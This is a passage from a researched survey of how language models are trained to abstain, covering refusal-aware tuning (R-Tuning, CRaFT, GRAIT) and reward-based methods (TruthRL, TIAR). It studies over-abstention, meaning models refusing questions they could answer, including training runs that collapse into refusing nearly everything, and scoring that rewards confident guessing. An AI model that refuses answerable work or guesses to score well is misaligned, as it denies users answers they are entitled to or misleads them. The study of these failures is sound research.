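More hallucination doesn't always increase breadth. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) found a collection of languages for which a generator can stop making errors but can cover only a vanishing share of the true statements, and no amount of hallucination increases that share. Their collection is uncountable. For countable collections, if there are no deadlines, a generator can eventually stop making errors and still cover half of the true statements. Ganju and colleagues also don't assign a penalty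 to false statements, so a shop can't use their theorem to decide how many wrong answers to accept in exchange for wider coverage.

### When a model's parts compete

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) has the most sweeping title of these papers, but its theorems apply only under particular conditions. The main one treats the parts of a model as bidders in an auction. Each part has some private knowledge and competes to influence the answer. Karpowicz wants four things from the auction:

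- Each part does best by reporting its knowledge truthfully, whatever the others do.
- The credits and charges to the parts add up to zero, which represents creating no information beyond what they supplied.
- Every part with relevant knowledge has a reason to take part.
- The answer is the best one that the available knowledge allows.

The theorem is that these four can't all hold when the parts contest a fact they all have. If a model has two parts, each with a different fact worth one point, the answer is worth 0 when neither reports, 1 when only one does and 2 when both do. The total is the sum of a separate contribution from each part, so the credits and charges can balance. If both have the same fact, the answer is worth 0, 1 and 1. Separate contributions can't produce those totals, because two contributions of 1 would add up to 2. A classic result about auctions fixes the form of the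 payments that keep the parts truthful, and with this overlap those payments can't always sum to zero.

Karpowicz says the theorem doesn't show that any particular answer is false, or that the conflict must arise for every model or question. The conflict disappears if one possible answer expresses the whole relevant truth, and it can also disappear if honesty only has to be beneficial on average. The paper defines hallucination as excess confidence, so even a correct answer can count as a hallucination. A related theorem measures this excess inside a transformer, the network design behind most language models, but the measurement depends on how the analyst divides the network into parts, even though the output stays the same. Karpowicz leaves empirical tests to future work, and for now the theorem doesn't give developers a minimum error rate to plan around.

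### Does less breadth mean more brittleness?

The theorems support the claim that avoiding hallucination reduces a model's breadth, at least in their own settings. They don't show that a narrower model must fail more when its inputs change, because none of them covers a change between training and use. Kalai and Vempala assume a world that stays the same, and Kalavasis and colleagues judge a model against the same language its training examples came from. Kalai and colleagues do list unfamiliar questions as a cause of errors, but only informally, with the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.

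The argument overlooks that two assistants can answer the same share of questions overall but differ in how brittle they are. Suppose the shop's assistant answers 90% of questions about kettles and toasters but only 10% of those about air conditioners. If 5% of questions are about air conditioners, it answers 86% overall. If their share rises to 50%, it answers only 50%. An assistant that answers 86% of questions about every product would still answer 86% after this change in demand.

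The argument therefore needs the further premise that the system's gaps are concentrated in certain areas and the new questions fall into them. Even then, it shows only that coverage will fall. Errors will also rise only if the model answers questions it should have declined, and narrowness alone doesn't make it do that. The system with the database and the calculator is extremely narrow, but it would decline unfamiliar questions on any topic. It could still make errors if its stored answers went out of date.

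Kleinberg and Wei supply part of the premise. A generator can produce half of a ranked list and still neglect a whole topic or style, which they call a "sparse hole". Their stricter measure of breadth requires the generator to cover some minimum share of every sufficiently large region. The best share any generator can guarantee is zero for some lists of candidate languages and one half for others. When statements vary along two or more dimensions, the best guarantee for one possible true language can require a worse one for another.

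So gaps can be concentrated, and sometimes no generator that stops making errors can avoid that. But Kleinberg and Wei don't model users whose questions move into a gap, and none of the other theorems here shows that users' questions will do so. The usual statistical guarantees for answer thresholds assume that new questions resemble the old ones. Whether questions move into a gap depends on the product and its users. The shop can look for gaps by measuring coverage separately for each type of appliance, including any it is about to sell.

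## Teaching a model by example to say "I don't know"

The most direct way to teach a model to say "I don't know" is by example. A developer finds questions the model gets wrong, replaces the answers with "I don't know" and trains the model on them. Researchers call this refusal-aware tuning. It usually reduces errors on questions like those in the training set, but the model also gives fewer right answers. On other questions, results range from large gains to no abstention at all, depending partly on what the model has learned to treat as a reason to decline.

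The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Ask the model each question in a training set, often ten times, and compare its answers with a reference answer.
2. Label the question known if at least half of the answers are right, and unknown otherwise.
3. Keep the reference answer for known questions and replace it with "I don't know" for unknown ones.
4. Fine-tune the model on these pairs, which means training it a little further.

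If the shop's assistant gets a kettle's capacity right in eight of ten tries, the training example keeps the capacity as its answer. If it gets a toaster's warranty period right in only two of ten, the answer in the training example becomes "I don't know".

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) developed an early version of this method, *R-Tuning*. They asked the model each question only once, and their main variant kept every reference answer and added "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. A model trained this way still gives an answer, so the developer can decide later how sure the model must be for its answer to be used. Most later work instead replaces the answer with a response such as "I don't know."

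### Why the model declines questions it knows

Models tuned to say "I don't know" can end up refusing far too many questions they could have answered. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite an earlier experiment in which this tuning reduced accuracy on TriviaQA from 45% to 29%. They attribute the excessive refusals to two faults in the training labels.

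One problem is that similar questions get opposite labels. The assistant may know the capacity of one kettle but not of the next model in the range. Its internal representations of the two questions are almost the same, yet one example teaches it to answer and the other to decline. If it can't separate them, it may decline both. To measure this, the team took each "I don't know" example and looked for a question with almost the same representation whose answer the model knew. They required a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means that two representations point the same way, and found many such pairs across models and question sets.

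The other fault is that labels become outdated. They describe the model before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes which questions it can answer, so an example may wrongly teach the model to decline a question it can now answer. In a short rehearsal, the team trained the model only on questions it already answered correctly and consistently, then tested it again. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the model improved on 69% of the questions it had mostly got wrong. On TriviaQA, the figure was 12% to 23%, depending on the length of the rehearsal. These figures count any improvement, however small, so the share of questions that went from unknown to known may be much lower.

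The team's remedy, CRaFT, removes both kinds of bad example. It drops unknown questions on which the model improved during the rehearsal. From the rest, it keeps the known questions with the most consistent answers and the unknown questions with the least consistent ones, which leaves a gap between the two groups. As a side effect, questions the model answers consistently but wrongly tend to drop out of the "I don't know" examples.

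### A better exchange, but fewer right answers

Zhu, Ma and colleagues judge the result by a score that simplifies to:

score = right − wrong × (right₀ / wrong₀)

Here right and wrong are percentages of all questions after tuning, and right₀ and wrong₀ are the same percentages before it. Randomly withholding the original model's answers scores zero, so a positive score means the tuned model gives more right answers than random withholding would at the same number of errors.

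On MMLU, CRaFT raised Llama 3 8B's score from 20.4 under plain refusal-aware tuning to 34.0, but it did so by abstaining more. Plain tuning removed 11.5 points of wrong answers and lost 2.9 points of right ones. CRaFT removed another 12.0 points of wrong answers but lost another 10.6 points of right ones. Across two models and four question sets, CRaFT left fewer right answers than plain tuning in seven of eight comparisons. CRaFT was meant to reduce over-abstention, but it mostly improved the trade-off between removing wrong answers and losing right ones. Someone who counts a right answer as +1 and a wrong answer as −0.5 would still prefer plain tuning on MMLU.

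*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) selects training examples by their gradients, the directions in which they would push the model's weights. Among questions the model can't answer, it keeps those whose gradients are closest to the group's average, since these teach declining most efficiently. It then gives more influence in training to the examples that push the model to decline questions it can't answer without also pushing it to decline ones it can.

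The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B, as percentages of right and wrong answers. They trained on MMLU for the tests on MMLU and ARC-Challenge (school science), and on TriviaQA for the tests on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

| Version | MMLU | ARC-Challenge (held out) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 / 33.1 | 80.6 / 19.5 | 66.8 / 33.2 | 40.3 / 59.7 |
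| Original, told it may decline | 50.0 / 17.0 | 65.3 / 14.4 | 53.9 / 20.8 | 31.1 / 38.6 |
| Plain refusal-aware tuning | 63.9 / 21.6 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 56.6 / 28.3 | 25.1 / 74.9 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 | 74.1 / 12.7 | 57.8 / 27.7 | 27.0 / 57.6 |
| GRAIT | 50.4 / 6.9 | 70.2 / 8.7 | 55.3 / 18.3 | 21.9 / 38.8 |

GRAIT has the fewest errors of the three tuning methods in every column. It worked best on an older model, Llama 2 7B, where it reduced errors on MMLU from 52.8% to 27.1% while right answers fell by only 2.1 percentage points. On ARC-Challenge, the same model's errors fell from 46.0% to 26.5%, and its right answers rose slightly.

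The results in the last column are much worse. After plain tuning on TriviaQA, Llama 3 declined no questions from Natural Questions, and its error rate rose by 15 points. GRAIT restored abstention, but the original model with an instruction in the prompt had the same error rate, and its rate of correct answers was nine points higher.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that tuning can reduce over-abstention but can't eliminate it. They measured how strongly each "I don't know" example pushed the model to decline unknown questions and known ones, and found a correlation of 0.886 between the two effects. An example that is good at teaching the model to decline unknown questions usually also teaches it to decline known ones.

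### What a tuned model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave a reason to expect a model trained to say "I don't know" to give that answer to unfamiliar questions. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, they argued that fine-tuning gives a model a default response. When the model knows about the subject of a training question, it can learn to connect the question to the answer. When it knows nothing relevant, it can most easily reduce its training error by learning the best blind guess for all such questions together, and it then makes the same guess on unfamiliar questions later.

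They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards the same split.

An experiment on TriviaQA compared three training sets. The first gave the true answer to every question, and the model trained on it made up answers more often as questions became less familiar. The second used "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, and the model instead declined to answer more often as questions became less familiar. The third had just as many "I don't know" examples but placed them at random, and the model declined about equally often whether or not it knew the subject. The "I don't know" examples therefore taught the model when to decline only if they were matched to unfamiliar questions. Training with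 rewards produced the same kind of fallback on unfamiliar questions.

This is encouraging for the shop, because an assistant with the right default should decline questions about air conditioners if the topic is unfamiliar to it. But Kang and colleagues drew their test and training questions from the same source, varying how familiar the questions were to the model but not their style or type. The default also depends on the network detecting that a question is unfamiliar, which it doesn't do for every question it gets wrong.

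### Confident errors about familiar subjects

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, October 2025) separates two kinds of factual error. An error is *unassociated* if nothing the model has learned about the subject led to it, as when a model with hardly any information about Brenda Johnston gives her birthplace as Portland. *Associated* errors come from applying a strong, genuine link to the wrong question, as when a model gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, where he once worked.

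To sort the errors, the team blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the prompt and measured how much the model's prediction changed. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for right answers. Llama 3 8B completed 3,506 of 12,293 prompts correctly and made 7,381 unassociated and 1,406 associated errors. Associated errors were 16% of all errors, but about 29% of errors on subjects with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages.

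The team then tuned the model to decline one kind of error at a time. For each training set, they paired 1,000 errors with ten different wordings of a refusal, and 1,000 correct facts with their original answers. They tested each tuned model on 200 new examples of each kind.

After training on unassociated errors, the model declined 82% of new unassociated errors but only 28% of associated ones. It also declined 29.5% of the facts it had previously got right, so it was no more likely to decline a confident error about a familiar subject than a correct answer. Training directly on associated errors hardly helped, since the model then declined 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones.

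Cheang and colleagues explain this by the model's internal states just before it answers. When the model has little information to draw on, these states resemble one another whoever the question is about, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 at a late layer. Tuning can teach the model to link this common pattern to "I don't know." For both associated errors and correct facts, the similarity was about 0.2, because each state carries information about its own subject. The two groups also largely overlap, so the model can learn little except the individual cases.

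This doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues. Their results are averages over questions that the model gets wrong for either reason, and such an average can look good even if the associated errors remain. CRaFT may do little for these errors too, because it favours unknown questions with inconsistent answers. The study covered short factual completions on two small open models, so the percentages may not apply to larger models that reason before answering. Still, it suggests that tuning could make the shop's assistant cautious about obscure appliances while it continues to give a bestselling kettle's descaling interval for a similar model that needs a different one.

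### One payphone problem

The strongest evidence that abstention can spread comes from *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, November 2026), which trained reasoning models on a single arithmetic problem. The problem asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call whose rate changes after the sixteenth minute, but it omits the initial rate.

They made a frozen copy of the model and gave it a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it wasn't. The model being trained saw only the question. At each training step, it wrote 32 attempts, and training moved its next-word probabilities closer to those of the instructed copy. After ten steps, they tested the trained model without any instruction on 744 questions in mathematics, history and science.

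| Qwen3-4B | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.6% | 47.0% |
| Original, with the instruction | 90.3% | 74.8% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 87.1% | 86.1% |
| Trained on the payphone problem with the rate restored | 90.3% | 45.8% |

The last row is a control. The two payphone problems differ by one sentence, and when that sentence supplied the missing rate, the gain disappeared. The improvement therefore came from the missing information, not from practice with payphones or arithmetic. Five short prompts with no mathematics, each missing necessary information, raised overall accuracy from 66.9% to an average of 80.7%. But the two problems on which the model and its instructed copy disagreed least left accuracy about where it started.

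Li and Gu found that the original model could already detect when a question was missing information. In nearly four out of five unanswerable cases, it noted the gap in its written reasoning, but in 42.7% of those it then made up an assumption and answered anyway. Training reduced that share to 4.5%. A probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after training (AUROC 0.96), so training changed how the model responded to missing information rather than its ability to detect it.

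Longer training can make a model worse. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached 80.4% overall accuracy after four updates but fell to 73.1% after ten. Longer training also made the larger models decline more hard science questions that they should have answered.

### Why the findings on transfer disagree

Other studies add to the apparent contradiction. Zhang, Diao and colleagues called abstention a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. They trained models on half of the subjects in a question set and tested them on both halves. They measured average precision, which rewards accuracy and higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. Their method, R-Tuning, beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons on the new subjects and in all six on the subjects used in training.

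Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, replaced 2.5% of the responses in a fine-tuning set with abstentions. They chose the examples with the highest estimated influence on questions with no known answer and questions with a false premise. Abstention rose most on those two kinds of question and much less on subjective or underspecified ones. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the researchers removed this instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

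| Study | What the training used | What was new in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Diao and colleagues | The model's own errors | Subjects | Better ranking in 4 of 6 comparisons |
| Zhu, Jiang and colleagues | Llama 3's own errors on TriviaQA | Question set | Plain tuning: no abstention |
| Cheang and colleagues | Unassociated errors | Kind of error | 28% declined, against 29.5% of correct facts |
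| Li and Gu | One problem with a missing premise | Subjects | Accuracy up from 63.0% to 83.3% on the out-of-domain questions |
| Luo and colleagues | Abstentions chosen for two kinds of unanswerable question | Kind of unanswerable question | Much smaller gains |
| *Enhancing Reliability* | Prompts with and without an instruction | No instruction in any prompt | Zero accuracy on unanswerable questions |

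The difference between a missing premise and missing knowledge probably explains the most. A reader can find a missing premise by checking the question, and the check is much the same in history as in arithmetic. To detect missing knowledge, a model has to assess its own memory of the particular subject, and associated errors give it little to detect. Li and Gu say that their method may not help with factual errors that the instructed copy can't detect. So their result supports using the method when customers forget to name their appliance, but not when the assistant has its facts wrong.

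The training procedure also has a large effect on how often a model declines to answer. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and their plainly tuned Llama 3 declined no questions on Natural Questions. Zhu, Ma and colleagues used nearly the same method but updated all the weights, and their model declined 57%. Its right answers fell from 40.3% to 17.2%, but abstention did not cause most of that loss. Ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA, without any "I don't know" examples, had already reduced them to 21.0%.

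Some of the disagreement comes from how the models are scored. Average precision covers every possible threshold, so a model can rank its answers well on a new subject and still decline far too many or too few of them. A refusal rate on unanswerable questions doesn't measure whether the model also declines questions it could answer. R-Tuning's models declined 87% to 99% of questions in three such sets, but a model that declined everything would score 100%.

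Training a model to abstain can also make it decline related questions that it should answer. In *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024) taught models to avoid harmless topics and used a map of related concepts to see what else they declined. A model that must avoid rivers, for example, should decline questions about the Nile but still answer questions about oceans. Four fine-tuned models declined an average of 87% of questions on the assigned topic and 79% on its subtopics, though the training data had included subtopics. They also declined 31% of questions on neighbouring and broader topics and 52% on combined topics such as "water bodies in England", all of which they should have answered. These models were trained to avoid a topic even if they knew the answers, but refusal-aware tuning could have a similar effect if most of its "I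 don't know" examples concern one product. For example, if a shop trains its model with many such examples about discontinued toasters, the model might also decline questions about current ones.

### Checks before release

With the original model's graded answers, a developer can sort the test questions into known and unknown and see which ones the tuned model declines. This gives two figures, the share of known questions lost and the share of unknown questions caught. For the shop's assistant, if tuning changed none of the answers it still gives and the original would have got 450 of the air-conditioner questions wrong, they are:

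| Test | Known questions lost | Unknown questions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Kettles and toasters | 135 of 800 (17%) | 165 of 200 (83%) |
| Air conditioners, nearly silent | 512 of 550 (93%) | 448 of 450 (almost 100%) |
| Air conditioners, still confident | 60 of 550 (11%) | 240 of 450 (53%) |

The two figures have to be read together. The assistant that rarely answers declines almost every question whose answer it doesn't know, but it declines questions whose answers it does know almost as often, so it can barely tell them apart.

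The shop can test a new domain without waiting for air conditioners by tuning on kettles alone and measuring both figures on toasters. It should separate the unknown questions about popular products from those about obscure ones, because a good overall catch rate can hide associated errors. It should also run the test with and without any instruction about declining.

After tuning, a model can answer wrongly or abstain on questions it used to get right, so the developer should count these two outcomes separately and compare them with those of a model fine-tuned on the same questions without "I don't know" labels. It is also useful to compare the tuned model with the original, first with an instruction to decline when unsure, then with a confidence threshold set so that it answers the same share of questions as the tuned model. If both versions of the original do at least as well as the tuned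 model on the held-out domain, the tuning isn't worth doing for that domain.

Evaluations should separately count responses that decline and then answer anyway. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found that some responses did both even when the refusal rate was near 100%. Later training can also undo a good result. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models that learned safety refusals first and abstention second lost much of their accuracy on knowledge questions, while the reverse order preserved it. A developer who adds another round of tuning should therefore measure both figures again.

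## Rewarding a model for abstaining

With reinforcement learning, a developer can teach abstention without first labelling each question as known or unknown. The model tries a training question, a grader scores the response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know" determine when answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. In practice, trained models often don't follow that rule, and a small change in one score can turn a useful model into one that declines everything. Whether a model that trained well then fails on new inputs is a separate question that fewer experiments address.

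### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Most tests, and many training rewards, give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai and colleagues point out that declining is then never the best choice. If the shop's assistant has a 5% chance of guessing a toaster's warranty period, a guess scores 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero. A search tool doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still has the higher expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful. They examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but its scale may rank "I don't know" below a fair response that contains hallucinations.

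They propose taking points off for wrong answers, as some school exams do, and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average:

p − λ(1 − p)

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when:

p > λ/(1 + λ)

With a penalty of λ = 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With λ = 3, the threshold is 75%. (Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) An assistant that is 60% sure of a descaling interval gains 0.2 points on average by answering when λ = 1 and loses 0.6 when λ = 3.

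Some developers change the score for abstaining instead. The general rule is:

threshold = (abstain − wrong) / (right − wrong)

If right answers score +1 and wrong ones −1, raising the score for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 raises the confidence threshold above which a model should answer from 50% to 75%. Tripling the penalty for wrong answers while leaving the score for abstaining at 0 has the same effect on the threshold.

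This is the best policy for a model that knows its own chance of being right. A model has to learn this policy by trial and error during training.

### How training compares responses

Most of the studies below use group-based reinforcement learning, usually a method called GRPO. The model writes several responses to the same question, and the grader scores each one. Training then makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The standard version divides each score's difference from the group's average by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

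With λ = 1, a group of eight responses with three right answers, one wrong answer and four abstentions has an average score of 0.25. The right answers score 0.75 above the average and the abstentions 0.25 below it, so training discourages abstaining on this question. If one answer is right and three are wrong, the average is −0.25, so abstentions score above it and training encourages abstaining. The switch happens when half the attempted answers are right, which matches the rule.

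If all eight responses are abstentions, they all score zero and none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from them, even if it would have answered the question correctly. This changes only if the model happens to try an answer, which it does less often the more firmly it has learned to abstain.

Developers usually add a penalty, known as a KL anchor, for drifting too far from the starting model. Since the starting model answers most questions, the anchor might seem to guarantee that a model that has learned to abstain too often can return to answering.

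### When training locks in silence

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the anchor can fail just when it is needed, as the model stops answering. The paper treats the decision to answer as a gate that opens with probability q. Both the reward gradient and the anchor's pull are multiplied by q(1 − q), so they shrink together as q approaches zero. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers one question in 10,000.

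Three conditions lead to this collapse:

- Answering every training question loses points on average.
- The model's decisions on different questions depend on shared internal settings, so a push against answering hard questions also discourages answering easy ones.
- Abstaining is one of the responses the model can choose during training.

In the class of models that Che and colleagues analysed, removing any one of these prevents the collapse.

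Suppose half the training questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. With λ = 3, answering everything scores −0.8 per question, declining everything scores 0, and answering only the easy half scores +0.3. Training can move a model from answering everything to declining everything without finding the better policy of answering only the easy half. Che and colleagues describe this with a "collapse law", in which the average reward rises towards zero and the remaining loss shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is training time. A developer who tracks only the average reward would therefore see steady improvement while the model stops answering questions.

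They reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, by training it on a mix of easier and hard factual questions on which answering everything would lose points overall. The model had to begin each response with a marker for either answering or refusing, so they could directly read its probability of answering. On 500 held-out questions from the easier group, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% right. In a control, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions and the median stayed at 1.000, so penalties for wrong guesses on hard questions had made the model refuse questions it could answer.

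A single run with a larger, 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. The model abstained on almost every question for about 6,000 steps, then recovered on most of them. A developer who stopped training after a few hundred steps would not have seen the recovery.

Dividing by the standard deviation creates another problem. In a group of seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets a normalized score of about −2.6 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A lone right answer gets about +2.6. So once answers are rare, training behaves as if λ were 1, and the threshold moves to 50% regardless of the intended threshold. With λ = 4.5, for example, the intended threshold is 82%, but training would encourage answers that are only 50% to 82% likely to be right. A common remedy for uninformative groups is to discard any in which all scores are equal and sample new ones. Che and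 colleagues prove that this doesn't change the expected push from the reward, per sampled response.

### Small changes in the reward

The best-known reward for abstention gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced it for group-based training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared TruthRL with confidence thresholds. They also tested how the score for abstaining affects coverage by training separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B with abstention scores of −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 and 0.

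When abstaining scored −1, the same as an error, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, a model following the rule would abstain only when its chance of being right was below 5%, but coverage dropped abruptly on all three question sets. Raising the score further had little consistent effect. On PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure subjects, coverage was 19.5% at −0.5 and slightly higher, 23.2%, for another model that got +0.5 for abstaining.

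Dividing by the standard deviation probably explains much of this jump. In a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the division cancels the size of the gap between the two scores, so a score of −0.9 for abstaining pushes the model towards abstaining as hard as a score of 0 does. The exact score for abstaining matters only in groups that also contain a right answer.

Wei and colleagues used the same reward but had much finer control over how often their model abstained. On CRAG, a set of factual questions, it declined 15.4% of questions when abstaining scored −0.5, 24.0% when it scored 0 and 33.7% when it scored +0.5. Their model answered from retrieved documents, whereas Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested recall from memory. The documents may have made right answers common enough for the exact score to matter.

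The starting model can matter as much as the reward. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that searches Wikipedia in several steps before it answers. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one 0, and a refusal earned a small fixed reward. The table shows averages over three sets of questions that each require several facts.

| Starting point | Reward for refusing | Refused | Answered correctly |
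|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0 | 1.7% | 49.3% |
| Standard model | 0.05 | 99.9% | 0% |
| Standard model | 0.20 | 92.1% | 0% |
| Model first shown example searches | 0 | 1.2% | 55.2% |
| Model first shown example searches | 0.20 | 23.9% | 48.8% |

With a reward of 0.05 for refusing, the agent should answer whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being right. Instead, it refused nearly every question, although the same model learned to answer about half of them correctly when refusing earned no reward. The agent probably found refusing before it had learned to search well, since a refusal takes one step and a successful search takes several. Training on 5,000 example searches beforehand prevented this collapse even at a reward of 0.20.

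The team's own method sets a different reward for each question. It estimates how often a model already trained to search gets the question right, and gives a smaller reward for refusing questions that model gets right more often. The reward also falls if the agent refuses more often than these estimates predict. With the best setting, the agent that had seen examples refused 19.2% of questions and answered 52.9% correctly. The share of its answers that were right rose from 55.9% to 66.2%. The method also avoided collapse when training began from the standard model.

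*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar adjustment within each group. It starts from TruthRL's reward, then favours abstaining if most attempted answers in the group were wrong and discourages it if most were right. The adjustment worked at overall strengths of 0.5 and 1, but both accuracy and the quality of abstention collapsed at 0.3. The researchers trained each version only once, so the collapse could be due to chance. The adjustment also can't help when every response in a group abstains, because there are no attempted answers from which to estimate difficulty.

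### A race between accuracy and abstention

Training also changes the model's accuracy, which the comparison with the threshold has so far treated as fixed. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, scoring +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Before this training, 70.1% of the model's answers were correct, so answering should on average score higher than abstaining for penalties up to about 2.3.

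With a penalty of about 9, the model stopped answering in both runs. With a penalty of about 3, it kept answering in the only run, even though its initial accuracy was below the 75% threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov explain such cases by two opposing effects of training. Below the threshold, training makes the model attempt fewer answers, but practice makes those answers more accurate. If accuracy passes the threshold while attempts are still common, the model recovers. Otherwise, it stops answering before its accuracy gets that high.

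They tested this explanation on a logic task. The model could collect a sure reward by claiming, without proof, that a statement followed from some rules, or try for a larger reward by demonstrating that it didn't. In a control they called the lottery, demonstrations were rewarded at random at the model's initial success rate, so getting better at them earned nothing extra. All nine lottery runs below the threshold collapsed. Of the nine matching runs in which a real checker judged the demonstrations, five avoided collapse and two were undecided. They ran no lottery for abstention, so this is only a plausible explanation of the mathematics result.

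The theory suggests training under a lenient reward first and making it stricter once accuracy has improved. On a harder version of the logic task, models trained this way ended up giving the honest verdict 78% to 82% of the time, compared with 20% to 47% for models trained under the strict reward from the start. For the shop, this would mean starting with a small penalty for errors and raising it later, but Bottman and Oblomkov didn't try this schedule on abstention.

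### How the finished models handle new questions

The reward sweep, the search-agent study, the collapse experiments and the race all show that training results are sensitive to the settings used. They provide little evidence about whether a finished model is fragile, because each team tested its models on the same kinds of questions it trained them on. A developer can detect this kind of collapse before release by measuring coverage, but a failure that appears only on new inputs is harder to catch.

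Wei and colleagues tested for brittleness more directly, by training TruthRL on CRAG and evaluating it on three other question sets. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B without retrieved documents, as percentages of all questions. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Test | Right / wrong before | Right / wrong after | Coverage after | Selective risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
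| CRAG | 40.1 / 44.5 | 38.7 / 16.3 | 55% | 30% |
| Natural Questions | 43.9 / 49.2 | 43.8 / 30.9 | 75% | 41% |
| HotpotQA | 34.0 / 53.9 | 33.2 / 18.9 | 52% | 36% |
| MuSiQue | 10.5 / 64.7 | 8.2 / 16.0 | 24% | 66% |

Errors fell on every set and the model lost few right answers, so the caution it learned on CRAG carried over. However, the error rate among its answers did not stay the same. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, two-thirds of its answers were wrong. Under TruthRL's reward, a model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, so this one would have scored higher on MuSiQue by declining every question. Qwen2.5-7B also gave more wrong answers than right ones on MuSiQue and Natural Questions. Both models still improved on their starting points, but a developer that measured a 30% error rate on familiar questions would have been wrong to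 promise that rate for all questions.

Wei and colleagues also tested their CRAG-trained models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The model trained with TruthRL got 84.6% right, compared with 83.0% before training, and declined 2.7%. The model trained with R-Tuning, which teaches abstention by example, got 2.4% right and declined 91.3%. This isn't strong evidence that learning from rewards transfers better than learning from examples, because the "I don't know" examples weren't the only cause of R-Tuning's low accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning on CRAG's reference answers, without any such examples, reduced accuracy to 16.3%. Learning to copy short factual answers had damaged the model's mathematics, and R-Tuning mostly turned the resulting errors into refusals.

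Pan and colleagues tested *TIAR* more widely, on 31 sets of questions that include false premises, missing context and facts nobody knows. It scored better than TruthRL on abstention in 17 of the sets, with almost the same accuracy. With one training run each, 17 out of 31 is close to what chance would produce. Both models had trained on CRAG, so the comparison also doesn't show how much either model's performance dropped on new questions.

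Che and colleagues suggest two reasons why TruthRL and *TIAR* avoided the collapse. Both use a penalty of 1, which already puts the threshold at 50%, so moving it there changes nothing. Their training questions may also have been easy enough for answering to earn more reward than abstaining. Neither condition holds for a developer who needs a high penalty on hard questions.

### Training the stated confidence instead

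A developer can avoid the choice between answering and abstaining during training by making the model always answer and state its confidence. The deployed system then withholds answers below a threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models this way with the following reward, where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

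reward = y − (c − y)²

At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one earns −0.64. The squared term is the Brier score, a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is p and the model states it, the expected reward is p². Answers that are more likely to be right therefore earn more on average.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The scoring rule also matters. The logarithmic score is proper too, but its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier score, a model with a 30% chance of being right would score about −0.31 on average by giving its best answer with 30% confidence, and zero by giving an answer certain to be wrong with zero confidence.

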